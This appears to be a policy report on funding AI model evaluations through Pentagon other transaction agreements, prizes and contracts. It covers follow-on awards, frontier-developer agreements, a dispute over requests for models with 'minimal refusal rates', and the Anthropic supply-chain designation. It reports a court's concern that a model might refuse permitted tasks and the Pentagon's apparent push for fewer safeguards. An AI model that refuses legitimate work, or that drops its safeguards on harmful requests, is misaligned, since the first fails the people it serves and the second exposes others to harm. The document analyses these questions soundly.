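Follow-on production is the more natural route for the later rounds. The term covers more than manufacturing, since a definition that Congress added in December 2024 includes awards to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement the results" of a successful prototype project for continued or expanded use by the department. Running a proven evaluation method on each new model fits that wording well. The Army's follow-on award to REAN Cloud was also for services, and GAO did not object to that, although it found other faults with the award.

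If a supplier won a prototype OTA in a competition and completed the prototype successfully, the agency can award it follow-on work without holding a new competition or showing again that the project meets one of the four conditions for a prototype OTA. The follow-on can be another OTA or a standard contract, so an agency could try out an evaluator under an OTA and then hire it under a FAR contract.

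If a follow-on award is expected to cost more than $100 million, including all options, a senior official must determine in writing that using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress. Few evaluation programmes would reach that level. In a hypothetical example, an agency pays $1.5 million for a prototype in which the supplier builds the method and runs the first three evaluations. If the remaining 57 evaluations cost $440,000 each, the follow-on costs about $25.1 million.

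By then the agency has seen three evaluations and should understand the work better. But it can negotiate with only one supplier, and the supplier knows this. The agency could pay two teams to build competing prototypes and choose between them before making the follow-on award. The second team would cost another $1.5 million, or about 6 percent of the follow-on's value, so the competition would pay for itself if it lowered the follow-on price by slightly more than that. The agency would also have a second trained evaluator if the first one failed.

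The law does not define successful completion, so the prototype agreement should. For an evaluation method, a sensible criterion would be that a second team can repeat the tests using the supplier's records and get similar results. The agency should not define success as finding a certain number of flaws or showing that a model is safe, because the supplier's chance of a $25 million follow-on award would then depend on the results it reported.

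### How the REAN Cloud award failed

The Oracle decision shows how an agency can lose a follow-on award even when the prototype agreement was valid. In January 2017 an incident damaged servers used by US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which then looked for a way to move old software to the cloud. It worked with the Pentagon's innovation unit, which published a short announcement and received 21 outlines from companies. In May 2017 the Army signed a six-month, $2.4 million prototype OTA with REAN to move up to six applications.

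In August the Army expanded the agreement to include moving "enclaves", groups of connected systems, and raised its value to $9.0 million. TRANSCOM concluded in November that REAN had done what the agreement required, although the enclave work was still going on. On 1 February 2018 the Army awarded REAN a follow-on production OTA with a ceiling of $950 million, which other parts of the department could also use. The ceiling was more than 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype and about eight times TRANSCOM's cost estimate. After Oracle protested, the department ordered the Army to cut the ceiling to $65 million and limit the work to TRANSCOM.

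GAO upheld the protest on two grounds. First, the prototype agreement did not mention a follow-on award, and the law at the time allowed one without competition only if the agreement provided for it. The Army's general call for proposals had advertised "possible follow-on production", but GAO said a call for proposals is not a transaction. Second, REAN had not finished the prototype project. The Army argued that the follow-on covered only capabilities REAN had already demonstrated, but GAO held that the enclave work became part of the project when the Army added it to the agreement, so REAN had to complete that too. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the award and either hold a competition, justify not holding one, or check whether its OTA authority allowed a new award.

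Congress has since relaxed the rules. An agency no longer has to mention a follow-on in its request for proposals, and the December 2024 amendments allow separate follow-on awards "with respect to" a prototype transaction as well as those provided for in the transaction itself. This probably removes GAO's first objection, but the wording leaves some room for dispute. The agency can avoid that dispute by including a follow-on clause in the prototype agreement.

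The supplier must still complete the prototype before it can receive a follow-on production award, although the department may now judge completion separately for each subproject in a consortium. New AI models arrive all the time, so an official with a working prototype agreement will be tempted to add the latest one to it. Each addition gives the supplier more to finish before it can receive the follow-on award. It would be safer to close the prototype after an agreed number of tests and evaluate later models under the production award.

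The case also widened the group of companies that can object. GAO generally does not review OTA awards, but it does review protests that an agency has used its OTA authority improperly. The Army argued that Oracle had no standing because it had not submitted an outline. GAO disagreed because the announcement differed so much from what the Army bought. For example, the announcement included geospatial services and data analysis, which TRANSCOM did not want, and described a government or on-premises cloud, whereas TRANSCOM wanted a commercial cloud located elsewhere. If an agency advertised for a red-teaming tool and then bought a three-year evaluation service, companies that ignored the advertisement could make a similar argument. The Court of Federal Claims also hears procurement protests, and it decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction over a particular OTA.

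### What 18 weapon programmes did next

GAO's 2025 review gives some idea of what agencies do when a prototype ends. Of the 18 weapon programmes in its sample, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using follow-on authority. Two planned to use it, two planned to rely on successive prototype OTAs, and four had not settled on a path. The plans were less firm than these counts suggest. The Army was still assessing the follow-on option for one of the two programmes counted as planning to use it, and one of the four undecided programmes was a howitzer project the Army had cancelled in 2023.

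The clearest example of planned follow-on production is a Space Force software system for controlling missile-warning satellites. In September 2023 the Space Force gave prototype OTAs to four competing teams, and it intends to make a production award in 2028. Officials said the project suited an OTA because it was relatively small and mostly software. That makes it more like an evaluation programme than a new missile would be. The officials cared more about saving time by not holding another competition than about whether the production award would be an OTA or a FAR contract.

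The two programmes that rely on successive prototypes belong to the Space Development Agency, which builds satellites designed to last five years and replaces them with improved versions under new prototype OTAs. Each generation of AI models also needs some new tests, but if every round of evaluation must contain something new to count as a prototype, the scores become harder to compare between rounds. An agency that needs quarterly results could also easily miss a round while negotiating the next agreement.

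The ten programmes that chose standard contracts needed further development and testing, and officials had several reasons for doing that work under FAR rules, some of which have little to do with evaluations. A complex weapon may need new factories, supply chains and maintenance plans before production can begin, while an evaluator mainly needs staff, computing and access to the model. Army officials on some large programmes wanted to use production OTAs but said their leaders considered the programmes too expensive for that. A $25 million testing programme would probably not meet the same resistance.

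Officials also said that follow-on authority lacked provisions for maintenance. That objection should be weaker now, because the 2024 definition expressly includes sustaining a prototype's results. For an evaluator, sustaining results would presumably include replacing leaked test questions and updating the tools that run the tests.

The officials' concern about seeing suppliers' costs applies more directly to evaluations, because an agency that buys 57 of them from one supplier has good reason to want cost data. But the officials also thought OTAs suited commercial products and nontraditional contractors, and many evaluators are nontraditional contractors selling something close to a commercial service. The 18 weapon programmes therefore don't show that agencies should move evaluators to standard contracts, especially since none of them was a testing service.

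Moving to a standard contract can also be difficult for small firms. In two Army programmes, nontraditional subcontractors struggled with cost accounting requirements. In one, the lead contractor helped them comply, which added two or three months to the schedule. In the other, the lead contractor bought the smaller company. A takeover may be a good solution for a supplier of laser parts, but it could destroy the independence that an agency was paying an evaluator for, particularly if the new owner also sells AI systems.

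An agency can award a production OTA before the prototype is ready. Microsoft received a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The programme then had hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled it back and planned a new competition. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling. An agency that moves an unreliable evaluation method into production could similarly pay for years of results it can't use.

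### Scale AI's $100 million agreement

The AI company Scale AI has gone from prototype to production. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025), the company's own announcement, reports that Scale worked with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) on a series of prototype agreements for two and a half years. The two then signed a five-year OTA with a ceiling of $100 million. Any part of the department can use it to buy access to Scale's products, including on networks that handle top-secret information.

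Very little of what the agreement covers looks like safety evaluation. Harris describes a system for preparing data, a platform for building generative AI applications and a tool that helps intelligence analysts search large amounts of text. Evaluation comes up only as one use of these products. Government staff can test models they have adapted on the generative AI platform, and an Army researcher mentions using labelled data to train and evaluate target-recognition systems. In both cases the customer checks its own system with Scale's help rather than hiring an outsider to look for dangerous behaviour.

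The announcement gives no separate figure for evaluation, so the $100 million is not a measure of spending on AI safety. Total spending may also fall short of that amount, because the $100 million is a ceiling, averaging $20 million a year, and no part of the department has to place an order. The agreement is still evidence that the department can move a nontraditional AI supplier from prototypes to a multi-year OTA. An office that needs the product later can also order it without negotiating a new agreement.

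### Buying evaluations as a commercial service

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, may have opened a simpler route by changing commercial solutions openings, the selection process that begins with short outlines from companies. The act made no substantive change to the follow-on rules for prototype OTAs. The amendment history in the U.S. Code lists only a technical correction to that section.

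Previously, the Pentagon could use this process in place of ordinary procurement only for "innovative" commercial products and services. *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025) explains that section 1823 extends it to all commercial products and services, and to existing products that need little further development. The section also lets the Pentagon make follow-on production awards to companies chosen this way. In *NDAA*, a Nextgov commentary, the lawyer Jeremy Burkhart adds that these awards can be OTAs.

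For recurring evaluations, this could remove much of the difficulty with the twelfth run, because the agency would not have to argue that a routine test was still a prototype. It could describe the work as a commercial service from the beginning, choose an evaluator through open competition and buy later rounds from the same firm. An evaluator that already sells similar tests to AI developers would have a good case that its service is commercial. That case would be harder to make for a test that no private customer would buy, such as one built around classified military tasks.

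Nextgov treats an open competition at the start as enough to make the winner eligible for a follow-on award without further competition, but according to Prince and colleagues, such awards still require justification and approval. An agency that plans three years of testing should allow time for that paperwork, at least until the department establishes how it will apply the section.

Other parts of the act weaken a common reason for moving evaluators to standard contracts, which is to see their costs. Section 1826 exempts nontraditional contractors from the FAR's cost principles and from having to provide certified cost or pricing data. Prince and colleagues ask how the department will run cost-reimbursement contracts without those principles. The act also exempts all contracts below $35 million from the federal cost accounting standards, so the invented programme, at $26.4 million, would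 be exempt whoever the supplier was. An agency may therefore learn no more about an evaluator's costs from a FAR contract than from an OTA. The head of the contracting activity can waive the nontraditional contractor exemptions, but only in writing.

GovWin's list of the act's provisions includes a partial substitute, Section 815, which lets nontraditional contractors submit their recent prices in place of certified cost data. An evaluator's past invoices could be the best price evidence an agency gets, though they would be less useful for pricing a new kind of test. Section 1833 creates a programme at the Defense Innovation Unit to help successful prototypes reach production, which could help an evaluator find a customer after its first project.

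### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could go further, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The bill was still in final negotiations on 2 December (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

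Three proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the chairman's draft of the bill, bear on recurring evaluations. Section 813 would allow officials to base the financial structure of a prototype OTA mainly on the supplier's demonstrated performance, its speed and how well the product meets the department's needs. This could favour evaluators with a good record and make it harder for new firms to get equally good terms.

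Congress funds research and testing separately from procurement, so an agency may have a working prototype but no money in the right account to buy more of it. Section 818 is a proposal that would let a senior acquisition official move up to 10 percent of a portfolio's research and testing money to a matching procurement programme, with 15 days' notice to Congress. It would not help an agency that pays for evaluation services from its operating budget, because the money could only go to procurement.

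Section 817 would authorise agencies to buy services billed by actual use, and to pay in advance for some cloud and other technology subscriptions. It would apply beyond the Pentagon, so a civilian tester such as CAISI could also benefit. An agency could then pay for the computing each evaluation uses, without having to guess in January how many models developers will release by December. The agency would still need a separate price for analysis, because an agent that fails a task in ten minutes uses little computing, but a person may need several hours to work out why it failed.

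## What do the Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI developers say about testing?

Four prototype OTAs are the closest the US government has come to paying developers for safety work on their own models. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed the first with OpenAI in June 2025 and the others with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each is worth up to $200 million. The agreements mainly pay for prototypes of military AI tools, but they also cover some testing and forecasts of risk.

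Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments that the news site obtained with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government heavily redacted many of these pages. For example, it removed the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

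The release includes OpenAI's February 2026 amendment for work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents. The OpenAI amendment has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the unreleased ones might.

### What the developers agreed to do

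All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the department's plans for using AI. Their engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

In return, the department can brief the companies on its missions and give them "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" (sets of test questions). These help a developer adapt its model to military work. But once the developer has seen a benchmark, the department would need a separate set of questions that the developer hasn't seen to find out whether the model had really improved.

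The task closest to safety work is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies try to predict the dangers of their next models and features. The stated reason is that developers can see clearly what is coming and can help the department avoid "strategic surprise". The department is paying for informed opinions, which another tester could not repeat as they could a measurement.

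OpenAI's documents also list the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of models for national security problems. The word "refinement" suggests that the aim is to make the models work better for the department. Testing a product, fixing what fails and testing it again is normal product development. It may well make the model safer, but it doesn't give the buyer an independent assessment.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes another testing requirement from the February amendment. Before deployment, any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous verification, validation and testing to show that the systems work as intended in realistic conditions. The requirement comes from a Pentagon directive of January 2023. The quoted passage does not assign the tests to anyone or set a budget for them.

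OpenAI provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and controls the safeguards around them, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs). The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on use. The check is independent of the Pentagon, but OpenAI would also be judging how well its own safeguards work. Since OpenAI can update the classifiers, any government test of them could soon be out of date.

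### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million obligation

The Pentagon's award notice describes OpenAI's agreement (HQ0883-25-9-0012) as a fixed-amount prototype OTA valued at $200 million. The department obligated $1,999,998 at signing, about one percent of that value. The notice appears in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. OpenAI called the $200 million a "ceiling" in a statement quoted by The Washington Times.

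DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the four awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders work as its needs change. The official notice shows that OpenAI's agreement was not this type of contract. The mistake is understandable because the large figure in both kinds of agreement is only a limit on what the agency may spend.

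By the end of March 2026, the database showed a value of $1,999,999, all of it obligated. The total had risen by only one dollar, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The entry has some oddities, such as placing the work in Las Vegas when, according to the award notice, most of it will take place in the Washington area. It might also leave out money for classified work. The entry is good evidence that the Pentagon publicly committed about $2 million, but it doesn't rule out further payments.

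In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a one-year prototype OTA with OpenAI for training on an AI platform and obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* calls this the company's largest public payout from the federal government. The CDAO agreement has a ceiling 57 times as high, but public records show less money obligated under it.

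The gap between ceiling and obligation lets the Pentagon stop after disappointing early results without having committed the other 99 percent. Because the amount is fixed, OpenAI also bears any overrun on the work the department has funded. But a supplier promised so little money has little to lose by leaving, which limits the department's influence over it.

OpenAI has to assign staff to the project without knowing whether more money will follow. A large company can accept that if it expects the prototype to lead to bigger sales. The Intercept reports that the prototypes from these agreements became the basis for AI tools now in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, one of the conditions for follow-on production without a new competition.

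The same terms would be much riskier for a small evaluator. If the invented programme of 60 evaluations had a ceiling of $26.4 million and the agency obligated one percent, the supplier could count on only $264,000, less than the $400,000 cost of a single evaluation. A firm that hired staff for three years because of the ceiling could go bankrupt without the agency breaking any promise. The firm would be safer if, before hiring anyone, it asked the agency to obligate at least $2.2 million, the price of the first quarterly round of five evaluations.

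The $200 million ceiling is also a poor guide to spending on safety, because it covers the whole prototype project and no public document prices testing or risk forecasting separately.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed wording is about how often a model should decline a request. The Intercept found, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help choose airstrike targets.

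The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003. That version called for OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", defined as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates", but did not indicate which requests the models should accept. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

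OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which is a slightly narrower denial because it would not cover a version that a later amendment had replaced.

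The government's account of the document changed twice. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. The Justice Department lawyer on the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

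Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, also suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

The later agreement does not settle the dispute. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section on testing mission models under the same heading, but the government redacted the section's text. The next day, OpenAI said it was not giving the department "guardrails off" models. This fits either account, because a model can keep some safeguards and still refuse very few requests.

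The evidence that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals is strong, even though The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright and so is not a neutral party. OpenAI doesn't dispute that the released document contains the phrase, and it says the department proposed it. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to it remains unresolved.

The request alone matters to anyone who buys evaluations. A safety evaluator usually counts a model's refusal of a dangerous request as a success, but a military buyer may count it as a failure because the model did not do its job. Two testers could therefore measure refusals in the same way for customers who want opposite results.

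Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. A milder reading is that the department wanted a model that would stop refusing lawful military work. A single refusal rate can't distinguish between the two. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests that the buyer's rules permit and 100 that they forbid. A version that refuses 5 of the permitted requests and 95 of the forbidden ones has a refusal rate of 50 percent. Another version that refuses 5 permitted requests and only 40 forbidden ones has a rate of 22.5 percent. The second version would score better under a contract that required only fewer refusals, even though its lower rate comes entirely from accepting 55 more forbidden requests.

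A contract can avoid this by listing the kinds of request the model should accept and those it should refuse, and by requiring the tester to report the two rates separately.

### Paying developers to assess their own risks

Khlaaf objects to the risk-forecasting task mainly because it gives companies a conflict of interest. She said developers' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have tended to emphasise risks that suit the developers, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Warning of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, whereas a company may lose sales if it predicts frequent errors in its own intelligence summaries.

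Khlaaf had raised a different objection in 2025, when the Pentagon announced the agreements. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department took to make the awards, and that military systems have always needed an independent assessment of suppliers' claims. She accepted that some research projects might not need one, but argued that these projects did because the Pentagon intended them for "critical national security challenges". She said that even experiments can cause harm. For example, if the department trains a model further on military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

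The case for involving developers is that only they have seen their unreleased models fail, and outside evaluators can't forecast the risks of features they don't know about. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led one of the offices that later became the CDAO, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon should work closely with the companies to understand how they test their models. He also wanted the government to be able to run its own tests and combine the results with the companies'.

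Shanahan added that the government could do far more if the developers shared their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not answer the site's questions.

The Pentagon's CDAO said that it would assess the models' opportunities and risks during the prototype work, and that it was using "risk management practices". It would not say whether it had tested the models before making the awards. The department could have done thorough testing of its own in secret, but nobody outside can check.

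Khlaaf's objection is most persuasive if the department uses a developer's forecast to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. Paying for a forecast is easier to defend if other testers use it to decide where to look. Checking the forecast with four outside evaluations, at the invented price of $440,000 each, would cost less than one percent of a $200 million ceiling.

### The break with Anthropic

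Anthropic's agreement ran into trouble mainly over how the Pentagon could use Claude, rather than the quality of the company's work. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth told the department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later, according to the summary of court findings in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

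The Intercept reports that the two sides were negotiating a follow-up agreement to use Claude on classified military networks. A disagreement over the next amendment can end the relationship even if the prototype goes well.

OpenAI signed its own amendment on 27 February. It permits all lawful uses, but OpenAI says its safeguards and the agreement's wording rule out mass domestic surveillance and control of autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add more language on surveillance. OpenAI published the new language on 2 March, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had not yet formally signed it.

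The Pentagon ended its talks with Anthropic, and on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these actions and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

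The government relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled against the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

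On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions. It found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

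The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

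A developer in such a dispute can lose much more than the agreement itself. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that estimate, but even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the 2025 agreement.

The Pentagon also faces a risk if it depends on a supplier that can restrict its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. That concern is reasonable for software the military uses daily, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier, which the ruling allowed, than to punish the first one.

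The dispute could make developers more cautious about what they tell the Pentagon, although it was over limits on use and does not prove that the Pentagon would punish a developer for reporting a bad test result. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer with the same worry might hesitate to tell the Pentagon how often its model refuses military requests, or why.

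More immediately, an outside evaluation firm that uses Claude to write test questions or read records of a model's behaviour may have to switch to another model for Pentagon jobs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology in their work. A firm that switched would need to rerun some earlier tests, because a change in scores could come from the new grader as easily as from the model under test.

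## How do prizes and challenge competitions pay for AI testing, and what have they produced?

Entrants in a prize competition work at their own expense, so the agency pays nothing for failed attempts. Prizes suit red-teaming when the agency wants many people to look for failures that nobody has thought of yet. They are much less suitable for quarterly measurement, because no entrant has committed to taking part each quarter.

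### The rules for a federal prize

Civilian agencies, including the department that houses CAISI, can run prize competitions under 15 U.S.C. 3719, the general prize law for federal agencies. According to the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* (2018), the aim must be to "stimulate innovation" that could advance the agency's mission. The first contest to break a new kind of AI agent easily fits that aim, but the twelfth run of the same test is a poor fit, and it would also be hard to justify as a prototype.

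The agency has to advertise the competition widely and publish a notice on a public government website with the subject, the entry rules, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner. An agency could presumably keep its test questions secret, but it would have to publish what counts as success before the competition started.

To win cash, a company must be incorporated in the United States and have a primary place of business there, so a British evaluation firm would not be eligible. An individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Federal employees can't win for work they do as part of their jobs.

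The head of the agency appoints the judges, who can come from the private sector. A judge may not work for an entrant, have a financial interest in one or be related to one. These restrictions cover only ties to entrants, so if the contest is to break a developer's model and the developer has not entered, the law does not stop the developer's staff from judging. An agency that wants judges independent of the developer would have to add that rule itself.

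Companies can also contribute to the prize money, as long as the agency gives them no special consideration in return. A developer could therefore help fund attacks on its own model.

An agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the full amount or an outside donor has committed it in writing. Announcing a $200 million prize with only $2 million secured would be unlawful. This rule gives entrants a protection that OpenAI did not get from its Pentagon agreement. Entrants must waive most claims against the government, but they keep their intellectual property unless they agree otherwise in writing.

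A competition that awards more than $1 million needs the agency head's approval. One that offers more than $50 million also needs 30 days' written notice to two congressional committees. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3719*, a later release of the law, shows the same thresholds. Four quarterly contests worth $450,000 each would probably stay below the first threshold if run separately. If the agency announced them as a single $1.8 million competition, it would need the approval and all the money at the start.

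The Defense Department also has its own prize law, 10 U.S.C. 4025, for achievements in research, technology development and prototypes with a potential military use. Prizes can be cash, procurement contracts or other agreements, so a winning evaluator could receive further work. Guidance from OMB, the White House budget office, confirms that the general prize law does not limit powers like this one.

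Agencies have used prizes for years but have learned little about their value for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found limited information on whether prizes spur innovation and suggested that Congress might compare them with grants and contracts. The law already requires a report every two years explaining why a prize was preferable to those alternatives for each competition.

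### Contests, staged challenges and bounties

In a one-off contest, only the winners get anything for their work. The agency knows the maximum it can spend on prizes, but not whether anyone skilled will enter.

In a staged challenge, the agency pays the most promising entrants partway through. Some of that money goes to teams that later fail, but teams without rich backers can afford to stay until the end, and the agency can correct its mistakes between rounds.

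A standing bounty has no fixed end and pays a set reward for each qualifying finding, so several people may earn the reward, or nobody may. The buyer's bill is harder to predict because it depends on how many failures the model has and how quickly testers find them.

### What a $450,000 prize buys

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the entrants' total spending. They call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock.

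Suppose the prize is P, one entrant spends x and its rivals together spend y. The entrant's expected gain is P·x/(x+y) − x. The entrant should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when P·y/(x+y)² = 1. With n identical entrants, y equals (n−1)x, so each spends P(n−1)/n². Each wins with probability 1/n, so its expected gain is P/n − P(n−1)/n², or P/n².

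In a hypothetical contest with six entrants and a $450,000 prize, each entrant spends $62,500 and expects a net gain of $12,500. Now suppose the model or the test is confidential, so each entrant must first pay another $50,000 for secure facilities.

| Entrants | Each spends on the work | Expected gain before entry cost | Expected gain after $50,000 entry cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $112,500 | $112,500 | +$62,500 |
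| 3 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $84,375 | $28,125 | −$21,875 |
| 6 | $62,500 | $12,500 | −$37,500 |

At most three competitors can enter without expecting to lose money, and those three expect only to break even. A contest that needs secure facilities therefore loses much of the broad participation that makes contests attractive.

If the agency holds the contest every quarter, the limit on entrants depends on whether they can reuse their facilities. If they can, each has to recover $50,000 over four contests, which six entrants can just do at $12,500 per contest. If each round requires new facilities, the limit stays at three. The prize law allows entrants to use federal facilities if the agency makes them available to everyone on an equitable basis, so an agency with spare secure rooms could remove much of the entry cost.

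Even when entrants break even on average, their results vary widely. With six equal entrants, each has a 48 percent chance of winning none of the four contests. An entrant that won none would have spent $250,000 on the work and $50,000 on facilities for no return. A large company can absorb that loss, but a small evaluation firm might not enter again the next year. The agency could then have fewer entrants each quarter, although the prize had not changed.

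In the model, a contest is also an expensive way to buy a thorough evaluation. One evaluation costs the supplier $400,000 in the invented programme, but a $450,000 prize would get at most $112,500 of work from any one entrant. For two entrants to spend $400,000 each, the prize would have to be $1.6 million. The agency would get two evaluations at $800,000 each, compared with a fixed price of $440,000 for one under a contract.

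These results depend on the strong assumptions that entrants are equally able, know how many rivals they have, don't mind risk and care only about the prize. They also assume that there is one winner and that nobody can reuse the work elsewhere. In practice, people also enter to learn or to build a reputation, so a contest can attract more work than the model predicts. A cautious firm would do less than predicted. If one entrant is clearly better than the rest, weaker ones may stay away, which gives the favourite less reason to try hard.

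### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H, the federal health research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams used AI to build systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary open-source software without human help. The challenge did not test whether AI models were safe, but it is relevant here because it was large and staged, with public payments and a detailed study of the results.

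Forty-two teams entered. In August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that the best seven would each receive $2 million and advance to the final. A year later, it awarded the top three $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Prizes across the two rounds totaled $22.5 million, including $14 million for reaching the final. The last-place finalist earned $2 million despite scoring only 9.6 points to the winner's 392.8.

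*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team in the final also had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. No team used up either. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their systems on critical infrastructure software. This was sensible because winning a contest gives a team little reason to help others use what it built.

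The seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 percent) that the organisers had planted in the software, up from 37 percent in the semifinal, and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the event, gave the share found as 77 percent because it put the number of planted flaws at 70, which the organisers later corrected to 63. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten software projects.

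DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at about $152. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, which implies about 2,360 successes at that average. That is far more than seven teams could achieve by finding and patching every planted flaw once, so the count probably includes many duplicates. One team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The $152 excludes salaries and prizes, and the prizes alone were more than 60 times the spending on computing and language models.

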